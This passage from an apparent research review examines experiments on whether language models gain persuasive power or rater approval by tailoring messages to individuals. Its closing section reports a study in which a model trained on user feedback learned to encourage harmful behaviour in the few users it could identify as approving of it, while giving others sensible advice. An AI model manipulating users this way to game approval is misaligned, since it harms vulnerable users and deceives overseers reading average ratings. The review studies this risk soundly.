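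Campaign archives are better suited to estimating the gain from targeting. Tappin's (2024) talk *Quantifying the persuasive impact of ad-targeting*, on a project then under way, described simulating that gain using subgroup effects from hundreds of tests of real US campaign ads. This approach doesn't rely on just two policies, and it uses ads that campaigns paid for.

Guessing which messages suit which group appears to work poorly. Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, tested moral reframing, which rewrites an argument in terms of the values its audience is supposed to hold. He found that one message could be many times more effective than another with the same aim, but that the subgroup differences predicted by theory were "at best unreliable", with mixed results across issues. To benefit from tailoring, a campaign would therefore need both a low ρ and data of the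 kind Tappin and colleagues had from their first phase, showing how each group had responded to the particular messages.

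## Experiments that tailor messages to the recipient

A campaign can use a language model to write a new message for each person, based on whatever details it has about them, rather than testing ready-made ads and choosing among them. Experiments since 2023 on whether such messages are more persuasive have produced conflicting results.

The results conflict partly because the teams compared the tailored message with different things. Some used a generic message, written without any information about the reader, while others used a mismatched message, written for a different kind of person. Only a comparison with a good generic message can show that tailoring helps.

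### Little or no gain over a generic message

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested tailored messages on four issues: digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO and renewable energy. Participants first gave details such as their age, education, religion and party. For some participants, a program passed these details to GPT-4, which immediately wrote each person a message of about 200 words. Others read a message that GPT-4 had written from false details or from none.

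Across the four issues, messages based on correct details moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 6.20 for generic messages and 3.12 for messages based on false details. The difference between the correct-detail and generic messages could easily be due to chance (p = 0.226). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points for the benefit of tailoring. The top of that range is only about 14% of the generic message's effect.

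The generic message did significantly better than the tailored one on China (11.94 against 7.29) and NATO (8.37 against 5.62). On digital privacy, the tailored message's lead (8.02 against 6.37) was not significant. Messages written from false details did just as well on that issue (8.03), so any advantage there did not come from fitting the message to the reader. Giving GPT-4 more details about each person, up to nine, did not reliably help either.

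*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with Americans, one about immigration (1,862 participants) and one about politics in school classrooms (1,819). GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view. Some participants read a generic message, and some read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their demographics, party and ideology. Others had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons to change. Both kinds of message and the direct-argument conversations moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, with no reliable difference among them. Motivational interviewing was usually the weakest approach.

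Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more on a 100-point scale. If a message moves opinion by 3 points, tailoring would have to increase its effect by about half to be reliably detected. The experiment would probably have detected a gain of 70%, which Tappin and colleagues reported for targeted video ads. It would almost certainly have missed a gain of 18%, or about half a point, which the earlier model predicted for ten ads at ρ = 0.5.

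In the tailored messages, GPT-4 also mostly kept the arguments of the generic ones and changed the presentation. Argyle and colleagues had a language model summarize each message's core argument in a sentence, and the summaries for the two conditions largely overlapped. The researchers wanted this because it separates the effect of customization from that of argument quality. But if people differ mainly in which arguments persuade them, the design would miss most of the possible gain from tailoring.

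### Experiments that found an advantage

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people a side in short online debates on topics such as school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political party. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

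GPT-4 with personal information about the recipient had 81% higher odds of increasing that person's agreement than a human opponent without the information. This widely quoted figure combines the effect of replacing the human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the information. GPT-4 without the information had 22% higher odds than a human, a difference that could be chance. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives 1.49, so the information raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%.

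That comparison rests on 150 debates for each version of GPT-4 and has a p-value of 0.04, which implies a confidence interval from roughly 2% to 117%. Salvi and colleagues write that the personalized version "strongly outperforms" the other, but the data are also compatible with a negligible advantage. In every condition except personalized GPT-4, participants also tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue, so some of the measured effect may come from GPT-4 stopping people from persuading themselves.

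*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. Most tested whether people preferred messages that matched their personality or values. For example, GPT-3 wrote one iPhone ad for extraverts and another for reserved people, and the more extraverted participants tended to prefer the first. Of the 33 effects tested in the paper, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

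Only the last experiment compared tailored ads with generic ones. For each of 297 participants, ChatGPT wrote ads for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers that targeted the person's most distinctive personality trait. When only the first ad each person saw was counted, participants rated the personalized Rome ad 0.43 points higher than the generic one on a seven-point scale and would pay $117 more for the trip. For the sneakers, the differences were 0.17 points and $5, and neither was significant.

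In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) studied ten British political ads from Facebook. They used a language model to estimate how much each ad would appeal to people high in openness to experience, a personality trait that involves seeking out new things. Two samples, of 440 and about 800 people, then rated how persuasive the ads were. For each standard deviation of difference between the person's openness and the ad's, the rating fell by 0.07 or 0.08 points on a five-point scale. When ChatGPT rewrote ads to suit high or low openness, the effect was 0.03 points.

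Simchon and colleagues calculate that matching ads to personality would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000 than a typical mismatch would. But they count people as persuaded if their rating of the ad would cross the middle of the scale, which does not show that any of them would change their mind about a policy or a party.

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, used ads from the same collection. Across three experiments they recruited 1,767 people with especially high or low openness and showed each person ten matched ads and five mismatched ones. Participants rated the matched ads 0.15 to 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale. Half the matched ads came with a pop-up warning that the ad was probably tailored to the reader. The warning lowered ratings by only 0.03 to 0.06 points, perhaps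 because some readers took it as confirmation that the ad suited them.

The researchers conclude that the warning had no practically meaningful effect, but they counted any effect smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, and the whole advantage of matching was not much larger than that. In the third experiment, the warning removed about a third of the advantage. The evidence that warnings leave most of the advantage in place is therefore stronger than the evidence that they fail completely.

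Tailored messages were also more persuasive on average in older research. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and Madzelan, 2022) combined the results of 702 experimental tests, with 206,482 participants in total, of messages matched to people's motives, such as their goals or values. The average correlation between matching and persuasion was 0.20. For two groups of equal size, that is a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which would be 10 points on a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25. This is larger than the full effect of the generic messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment.

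### Donation appeals and frontier models

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations. Each participant read a social media post for each of six cancer charities, then had ten cents to keep or divide among the charities. People wrote half the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different type of person.

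In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones, and falsely personalized posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, each personalized post received 13.7% of the money available, about 23% more than the 11.1% for each generic post (p = 0.010). Falsely personalized posts received 11.0% each. Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts, but the second had new human writers, who this time wrote for readers like themselves. Either the new writers or chance could explain the change in results. Because the posts competed for a fixed sum, the experiment is better evidence of how people divide their money than of whether personalization would increase total giving.

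A much larger set of experiments provides only correlational evidence about tailoring. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 19,145 people. They assigned participants to models at random, so differences between models are causal, but they did not assign tailoring at random. They had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies, including asking about the person's situation and responding directly to their claims, and then looked at which strategies went with larger changes of opinion.

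Such correlations can arise because participants influence what the chatbot does. The strategy with the strongest association was urging the person to act, for example by signing a petition, and a chatbot may do that mostly with people who have already been persuaded. Similarly, an open-minded participant who talks freely gives a chatbot more to respond to. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting the correlations as causal.

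### The choice of comparison message

The table sets out the main differences between the experiments on messages written or chosen for individuals.

| Experiments | Details used | Comparison message | Outcome | Advantage for tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics, politics | Generic and mismatched | Opinion | No reliable advantage over either |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics, politics | Generic | Opinion | None detected |
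| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics, party | Generic | Opinion | Yes, but very uncertain |
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | Personality | Generic | Ratings, willingness to pay | For the trip, not the sneakers |
| Simchon and colleagues | Personality | Mismatched | Ratings | Small |
| Carrella and colleagues | Personality | Mismatched | Ratings | Small |
| Caffier and colleagues | Demographics, politics, religiosity | Generic and mismatched | Ratings, donations | Over generic, in donations in one of two experiments |

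Comparing readers who get a message tailored to them with readers who get one tailored to the opposite type can make tailoring look better than it is. Suppose a generic message moves everyone by 6 points. A tailored version replaces some of the general arguments with remarks aimed at one type of reader. Losing those arguments reduces the effect by 1 point for everyone, while the remarks add 1 point for the intended readers and subtract 1 point for the opposite type. The tailored message then moves its intended readers by 6 points and the others by 4. A researcher who compares the two groups finds a 2-point advantage for tailoring, although the generic message would have moved the intended readers just as much.

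Mismatched messages seem to put people off. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) reports two experiments with American adults that measured the benefit of matching separately from the harm of mismatching. Politically mismatched messages, such as appeals to conservative values shown to liberals, did more harm than matched messages did good. Caffier and colleagues found the same pattern in ratings of the GPT-4.5 posts in their second experiment. On a seven-point scale, generic posts averaged 4.94, personalized posts 4.93 and falsely personalized posts 4.55. Comparing personalized posts only with falsely personalized ones would have shown a 0.38-point advantage for personalization, even though personalized posts were rated no higher than generic ones.

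Comparing against a generic message can mislead too, if the generic message is weak. Matz and colleagues generated theirs with the prompt "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome". In the examples they print, the generic ad has about 70 words and the three personalized ones have roughly 90 to 120. Readers of any personality might prefer a longer ad that mentions more activities. Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as an expert in persuasion and work through a series of steps for both the generic and the tailored messages, and they found no gain from tailoring.

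A tailored message is easier to compare favorably with a carefully written generic message than with the best single message. Matz and colleagues showed each person one of five generic ads at random, and Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 write a new message each time. Neither team tested several generic messages and kept the best one. The formula for the tailoring gain assumes this selection, which made a large difference by itself in the campaign archives.

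The choice of comparison is only part of the explanation, because Salvi and colleagues found that personal information gave GPT-4 an advantage over the same model with the same basic instructions. They suspect that GPT-4 used the information to choose which issues to raise, since its writing style barely changed. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Choosing an argument to suit a particular opponent may matter more when there is room for only one than in a 200-word message that can include several.

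### Personal details and publication bias

Some researchers blame the failures on the personal details that the models received. The psychologists Teeny and Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected no gain from simple demographics, and that psychological traits would have worked better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain this information. Salvi and colleagues and Caffier and colleagues found gains from demographic details, which is evidence against the idea that tailoring needs a personality test.

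GPT-4 may also have made poor use of good details about the recipients. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that its picture of the groups it wrote for could be mistaken or stereotyped. A label such as "Republican, aged 50" doesn't include any information about which messages have worked on such people. In the earlier formula, q, the fraction of the differences in taste that the model predicted, may have been small, which would keep the gain small even if ρ were low. The experiments therefore measure what GPT-4 could achieve with a short prompt, and a stronger model might achieve more.

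Publication bias could help explain the large average in the 2022 meta-analysis. The tests it combines averaged about 294 participants. Suppose the true correlation were only 0.05, every test compared two groups of 147, and journals published only significant results in favour of matching. The published average would then be 0.14. With groups of 50, it would be 0.23. Publishing only such results could turn a very small effect into the reported 0.20, but most of the tests would have to be much smaller than the average.

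There are too few experiments on language models to check whether selective publication is hiding failures. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates of how models compare with human persuaders, only one of which involved personalization. One statistical test suggested that small studies reported inflated effects, while another found no sign of missing studies. However, Argyle and colleagues and Hackenburg and Margetts both published failures in a leading journal, so selective publication cannot be hiding all of them.

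### Seeming persuasive and changing minds

The experiments also differ in their measure of success. Simchon, Carrella and their colleagues measured perceived persuasiveness, as did Matz and colleagues in most of their tests. They asked people to rate messages against statements such as "This is a persuasive ad" or "Overall, I like this ad". Hackenburg and Margetts, Argyle and colleagues, and Salvi and colleagues measured attitude change, or how far people's views on the issue itself moved. A message can score well on the first measure without changing attitudes, for example if an extravert enjoys an ad full of nightlife but becomes no keener to visit Rome.

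Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment offers slight evidence of this gap. After giving their opinion, participants said what sort of person would find the message persuasive. Those who had read a correctly tailored message were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to say that this person would be "somewhat similar" to themselves. A few people noticed that the message fitted them, but tailored messages did not change opinions more than generic ones did.

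Matz and colleagues found a similar pattern when 320 people each read one iPhone ad and one speech on climate policy. People rated messages matched to them as more effective than mismatched ones, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but matching had no significant effect on how much they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician. The confidence intervals for the two kinds of outcome overlap, so this is weak evidence that the effects differ.

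*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive people found a chatbot and how far their opinions moved in the same conversations, though with only 24 participants. They argued with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual-reality headset, and in half the conversations the model received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. After the researchers told them, the difference fell to 0.33 points. The average difference over all the conversations was about 0.9 points, and opinions moved an extra 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position when it had the data.

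This experiment does not isolate the effect of tailoring, because the model was given instructions to judge the person's state and adjust its tone only in the conversations where it had the data. It also asked fewer questions in those conversations. A more assertive style might have impressed people whether or not it was tailored to them.

Tailoring does not always affect ratings more than behaviour. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, personalized posts raised more money than generic ones, with no sign that this depended on who had written them, but people did not rate the personalized GPT-4.5 posts any higher. This result and the debates, where opinions changed, show that tailoring can affect more than ratings.

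Researchers also disagree about whether ratings are a good proxy for persuasion. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between self-reported persuasion and attitudes or intentions. Critics reply that a correlation across people does not show that the highest-rated messages work best. A small invented example shows how the highest-rated message can differ from the most persuasive one.

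| | Ann's rating | Ann's change of opinion | Ben's rating | Ben's change of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message X | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Message Y | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Ratings and changes of opinion correlate at 0.71 across the four pairs of numbers, because Ann gives higher ratings and is easier to persuade than Ben. But both rate message X higher, even though message Y changes their opinions more, so a campaign that chose its message by ratings would pick the less persuasive one.

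Carrella and colleagues defend using ratings. They cite a randomized study of anti-vaping ads, in which the ads that people found more persuasive at the start left them less inclined to vape much later. They also note that their own scale included questions about whether people liked the ad and wanted to click on it. Hölbling and colleagues, however, warn that ratings may overstate persuasion, partly because people give the answers they think are expected.

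Approval training counts only the rating, so it rewards a message that people like even if the message changes nothing. A campaign would consider that message a failure. The experiments that political scientists find less convincing are therefore closer to the situation of a model in training. Coppock suggests that groups differ more in how they rate messages than in how far the messages move them. If he is right, the cross-group correlation is lower for approval than for persuasion, and experiments on attitude change underestimate how much a model could gain by tailoring its answers.

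The advantages in ratings are still modest. Everyone in Matz and colleagues' last experiment rated both a generic and a personalized ad for each product, much as a rater compares two answers. If the differences between each person's two ratings follow a normal distribution, about 56% of people would prefer the personalized Rome ad and 53% the personalized sneaker ad. In the earlier model, the corresponding figures for perfectly tailored answers, each the best of 100, were 53% at ρ = 0.9 and 68% at ρ = 0.5.

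The ads' win rates don't give an estimate of ρ, because nobody had picked either ad as the best of many. Personal taste should also affect ratings of a chatbot's answers less than ratings of ads, because developers often tell raters to look for accuracy, while an ad for Rome has no correct version. On the other hand, ChatGPT worked from only a brief description of one personality trait, whereas a model trained on a person's own past ratings would have direct evidence of what that person likes.

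## Preference training fitted to individual raters

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from tailoring in the most direct way, with 530 people from 52 countries. They trained one model on everyone's ratings, fitted another to each person's own ratings, and asked the same people to compare the two without knowing which was which.

The experiment builds on PRISM, a dataset for which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models in 2023. Each person wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four answers and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with a hidden score from 1 to 100. PRISM contains 68,371 ratings, about 46 per person, and unlike many preference datasets it records who gave each one. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues re-recruited 530 of the participants.

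### Ten numbers for each person

Every participant compared four models.

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained on human preferences.
- The pooled model was the base model after further direct preference optimization on the PRISM ratings, ignoring who gave them.
- The individual model had the same further training, plus information about who made each choice.
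- The profile model had no further training, but its prompt described the participant. Some descriptions gave only demographics, while others added the person's stated preferences and a GPT-4o summary of their past choices. Half the participants got an 8-billion-parameter version and half a 70-billion-parameter one.

A language model turns each piece of text it reads into a list of numbers. In the individual model, ten extra lists that correspond to no actual words come before the prompt. This prefix differs from person to person, and it is a weighted mix of ten prefixes that everyone shares:

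prefix for person i = w(i,1)·V(1) + w(i,2)·V(2) + … + w(i,10)·V(10)

The V terms are the shared prefixes, and the ten weights w(i,1) to w(i,10) are the vector that represents person i. Training adjusts the weights, the shared prefixes and the language model together to make people's recorded choices more probable. For each comparison, it tries to reduce

loss = −½ log P(choice | person's prefix) − ½ log P(choice | generic prefix)

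where P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. The generic prefix is the same for everyone, so the second term trains the model on what raters have in common.

Suppose one woman keeps choosing blunt answers. Training shifts her ten weights towards the shared prefixes that make blunt answers more likely. Other people's choices have also shaped those prefixes, so the model needs fewer of her ratings than it would need to learn her tastes from scratch. The model never receives her age or politics.

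### What the participants preferred

Each participant completed four rounds: one on any topic they liked, one on something connected to their values, one on something controversial, and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote one prompt, saw the four models' answers in random order and picked the best. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating the conversations.

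For the first answer, participants chose the individual model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the base model 22.0% and the profile model 17.7%. The table shows how much each kind of training added to the base model's scores on four measures. Log-odds are the units of the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Measure | Pooled model's gain over base | Individual model's gain over base | Extra gain from individual fitting |
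|---|---|---|---|
| First choice (log-odds) | 0.27 | 0.38 | 40% |
| Top rank after the conversation (log-odds) | 0.47 | 0.53 | 13% |
| Rating out of 100 | 4.33 | 5.78 | 34% |
| Price they would pay per week | $0.33 | $0.43 | 30% |

The individual model scored 1.46 points higher than the pooled model on the rating scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.8. In the final rankings, it beat the pooled model 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

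The profile model was rated 3.61 points lower than the base model. Adding the GPT-4o summary to the demographics made no clear difference. Much of the 3.61-point gap was due to length. The profile model's first answers averaged 262 characters, against 306 for the base model and 355 for the two trained models, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds of being chosen. After adjusting for length, the profile model was still rated 1.96 points lower than the base model, but people chose its first answers about as often.

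Length also explains part of the gain from training. With the same adjustment, the pooled model's gain falls to 2.54 points and the individual model's to 3.26, which halves the gap between them. The adjustment may overcorrect, since people wrote slightly more to the individual model, perhaps because they liked it, which made its conversations longer. The two trained models' first answers were about equally long, so length does not explain why more people chose the individual model's first answer.

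### Is 1.5 points a lot?

The individual model's lead of 1.5 points over the pooled model is small compared with the noise in a single rating, which had a standard deviation of about 22 points after allowing for the model, the subject and each participant's average. Kirk and colleagues were surprised that the lead was not larger, because they had thought that pooling the ratings of people who want contradictory things might make a model worse for each of them.

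The lead is about a third of the 4.33 points that pooled training added, and the tailoring gain is defined as this kind of ratio. But allowing for chance in both numbers, the ratio could be anywhere from about 3% to about 80%.

A third is also probably too high, because Meta's preference training had produced some of the shared gain before the experiment began. If that training had added 10 points for these participants, the total shared gain would be 14.33 points, and individual fitting would have added only 10% to it. The true figure is unknown because the experiment did not include a version of Llama without preference training.

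The experiment also did not run the individual model with the generic prefix as a control. The individual and pooled models differed in their training method as well as in whether they had information about the person, so some of the 1.46 points could come from the training method.

The lead could also have been larger. The individual model had to summarize each person in ten numbers, learned from a few dozen two-year-old ratings. Kirk and colleagues also suggest the pooled model may already have been partly personalized. If people returned to the same subjects and wrote in the same style as in 2023, their prompts would have contained clues about what they liked.

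Kirk and colleagues' estimates imply that the individual model was 0.3 points behind the pooled model when people could talk about anything, but ahead by 1.6 points on emotional wellbeing, 1.8 on values and 2.7 on controversial subjects. We would expect this pattern if people's tastes differ most on contested questions. But each figure has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the pattern could be due to chance.

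### Harsh raters and different tastes

Raters also use the scale differently. One person might score two answers 40 and 50, while another scores them 70 and 80. Their scores for each answer differ by 30 points, but both prefer the second answer.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured these differences for 1,394 PRISM raters. He started with a reward model trained on everyone's ratings and fitted a straight line for each person:

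predicted rating = slope × reward model's score + offset

The offset measures how generous a rater is, and the slope measures how much their ratings change with the quality of the answer. A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so Raj moved each person's slope and offset towards the average, and moved them further for people with fewer ratings.

These personal lines reduced the typical error in predicting a rating by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Most of the improvement came from the offset, which reduced the error by 7.46% when adjusted alone, compared with 0.74% for the slope. People's offsets had a standard deviation of about 11 points, so differences in how generously people rated were much larger than the gain from individual training in PRISM-X.

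The personal lines did not improve predictions of which answer people preferred. The reward model ranked the same 68.34% of pairs correctly with or without them, because a line that slopes upwards never changes the order of two answers. The 8.58% is therefore not a gain from tailoring answers to individual raters. A model that knew someone was a harsh rater could predict her scores better, but it could not use that knowledge to please her more.

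Differences in how generously participants score do not explain the 1.46-point lead in PRISM-X either, because every participant rated all four models and a harsh rater lowered all four scores. In comparisons between two answers, a rater's general harshness or generosity cancels out.

### What demographics and memories add

Raj also tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency predicted people's slopes and offsets. The only reliable relationship was between gender and the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. So demographics predict little about how people use the scale, but they could still predict which answers people like.

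The profile model in PRISM-X is better evidence about tastes, and its personal descriptions did not help. Kirk and colleagues also gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and the four conversations, and asked it to guess the person's ranking. It identified the favourite 40.1% of the time. Always naming the individual model would have been right about 31% of the time. Some of GPT-4o's advantage may have come from spotting conversations that most people would like.

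Kirk and colleagues warn that larger models with better prompts would probably make better use of a profile. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Participants built a profile from their own ChatGPT history and added recent events from their lives. They then compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with access to relevant memories and one without. After removing unreliable responses, the researchers had 821 judgements from 87 people.

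When the researchers told the models to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%, and the rest were ties. When the models were told to personalize as much as possible, the answers with memories did worse, at 34.6% against 49.3%. They did slightly better than the answers without, at 43.3% against 40.6%, when the models were told to use memories only if this would meaningfully improve the answer.

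The results also depended on the model. With the ordinary instructions, people preferred Claude's answers with memories by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred Gemini's answers without them by 59.5% to 30.7%. Some models can therefore use personal details to give better answers, but having the details doesn't guarantee an improvement.

### Raters who contradict themselves

A model can learn a person's tastes only if that person's ratings are reasonably consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical answers that the same person had rated in response to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. For the median rater, the share was 56.4%. The overall share can be so much lower because people who contributed many pairs count for more in it.

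One person saw the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another person saw the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice and rated it 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases with identical text as ratings that didn't reflect a real preference. Many of the repeated messages were trivial, like the greeting, so people may be more consistent about answers they care about.

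People also contradict themselves when choosing between two answers. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had originally called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". In PRISM-X, people ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time, even though they did the rating and ranking in the same session.

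If a person picks their preferred answer with probability p each time, they repeat their choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². A repeat rate of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8. Even a perfect model of this person's tastes could predict only 80% of their choices.

Noise of this kind does not bias the comparison between the individual and pooled models, because chance errors average out over thousands of ratings, but it limits how much the individual model can learn about each person. Suppose raters' liking for informal answers varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each rating has noise of 23.5 points, the spread Raj estimated. If a person rates 46 answers, half of them informal, a model could predict about 34% of the variance in this taste. With 460 ratings, it could predict about 84%.

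Screening out unreliable raters in advance would be difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues tested demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits, and these explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent people were.

People's general preferences seem more stable than their individual ratings. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of ideal AI behaviour, 92% agreed that the description still reflected what they wanted. Someone whose ratings are inconsistent can therefore still have lasting preferences, but it takes many ratings to find them.

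### An estimate of the tailoring gain

The tailoring gain depends on ρ, the correlation between what works on different raters, and q, the share of their differences that a model can predict. The estimates below are rough judgements, not confidence intervals, and are given as percentages of the improvement over a random answer.

If the model knows nothing about the rater, q is zero, so the gain is also zero whatever ρ is. This result comes from the formula rather than from a measurement, and it applies only if the prompt contains no clues about the rater.

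The best evidence on training **with the rater's own rating history** is PRISM-X. It gives a gain of 34% at face value, but two adjustments reduce this. First, Kirk and colleagues trained both models with the same penalty for moving away from the base model. In the formula's idealized version of such training, the model with more to gain moves further, so a gain of 34% would be √1.34 − 1, or 16%, if both models moved equally far. Second, the base model had already had preference training. If that training improved the model as much for the participants as the pooled training did, the 34% becomes 17%, and the first adjustment then reduces it to 8%. A reasonable range is therefore 8 to 34%.

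The middle figure of 16% also gives a rough estimate of ρ between individuals. If the ten numbers captured everything distinctive about a person's tastes, ρ would be 0.75. If they captured half of it, ρ would be about 0.6, and a model with perfect knowledge of those tastes could gain 30%.

**With demographics alone**, the gain on ordinary requests is probably between 0 and 5%. No study here measured q for demographics directly, but the failure of the profile model suggests that q is small. A value of 0.1 seems generous, and would give a gain of 3.3% at ρ = 0.6 and 4.9% at ρ = 0.5.

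Demographics could matter more for political persuasion, where party is often a strong clue. Hackenburg and Margetts's results are consistent with a benefit from tailoring of at most about 14%, but that is a percentage of a message's whole effect compared with seeing no message. In the earlier ten-ad example, choosing the best ad over an average one supplied 0.79 of its 1.79 points, so 14% of the whole effect would be about 32% of the gain from choosing (14% × 1.79/0.79). The conversion is crude, because Hackenburg and Margetts did not select their generic messages this way, but it suggests a range of 0 to about 30%.

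Tappin and colleagues reported a 70% advantage for targeted video ads, which is well outside that range. The same conversion turns it into a gain of almost 160%, which is a poor guide to ordinary answers.

| What the model knows about the rater | Estimated tailoring gain | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | The formula |
| Demographics, ordinary requests | 0 to 5% | Profile model in PRISM-X, with an assumed q |
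| Demographics, political persuasion | 0 to about 30% | Hackenburg and Margetts |
| The person's own past ratings | 8 to 34% | Individual model in PRISM-X |

The difference in approval is small even in the last row. Based on the first choices and final rankings in PRISM-X, a person would prefer the individual model's answer to the pooled model's about 51 to 53% of the time. Because of chance error, the true gain from rating histories could fall outside the range in the table.

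### Do campaign results carry over to training?

Campaign experiments may underestimate how much a model could gain from tailoring. A campaign might test a few dozen ads, while developers collect thousands of comparisons and training can try far more answers. Trying more answers doesn't change the proportional gain, but collecting more ratings from each person increases q, as in the example of informal answers. Years of ratings given to a chatbot could reveal much more about a person than one or two survey questions about politics.

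Campaign researchers also usually compare groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and averaging over a group hides the differences between its members. Even if the parties differ little in which messages work on them, two people in the same party could have very different tastes. So ρ is probably lower between individuals than between groups, which would help explain why rating histories seem more useful than demographics.

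Answers to a prompt can also differ more than ads for the same candidate, because they vary in length, tone and political slant, and some are refusals. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to judge each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and they often disagreed widely about which was better. Reward models also tracked the average human judgement less closely when people disagreed. Both results suggest that pooled training misses some real differences in taste. But part of the disagreement must be noise, and averages are harder to predict when the two answers are about equally popular.

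Models give a narrower range of answers than they could. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per request from each model and measured how similar they were. In 79% of cases the average similarity was above 0.8, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Training can reward only answers that a model sometimes gives, so a rater who would love a metaphor about boxing may never see one. The narrow range therefore limits the absolute gain from tailoring. Its effect on ρ depends on whether the missing answers would have pleased everyone or only some people.

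Other differences suggest that campaign results, and perhaps PRISM-X, overestimate the gain. Correctness matters more in a chatbot's answers than in ads, which increases the part of the score that raters share. The PRISM-X researchers asked for personal or contested subjects in three of the four rounds and told the models to keep answers to around 50 words. The gain is probably smaller for programming or arithmetic, where raters have more reason to agree.

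Inconsistent ratings are a bigger problem when a model learns from one person than in a campaign experiment, which can average thousands of responses to one ad. Pooling ratings from similar people, as PRISM-X does with shared prefixes, helps but also makes each person's model more like everyone else's.

The most important difference is that a campaign knows whom it is targeting. If the model has no information about the rater, more comparisons and a wider range of answers cannot produce a gain from tailoring. The higher estimates apply only if a developer trains on rater identities, as Kirk and colleagues did, or uses prompts that reveal something about the person who will judge the answer.

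## Models that infer who is judging them

A chatbot that remembers past conversations may have a lot of information about the user rating it. If a few users approve of answers that most people would reject, a model that can identify those users can give them such answers without losing everyone else's approval, and its average rating barely changes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) deliberately set up this situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in a small minority of users while giving the rest sensible advice.

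### Training on simulated users

All the users were simulated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and another language model, usually Llama 3 8B, played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The model being trained was also a version of Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training. Training repeated three steps.

1. The model talked to thousands of simulated users.
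2. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down.
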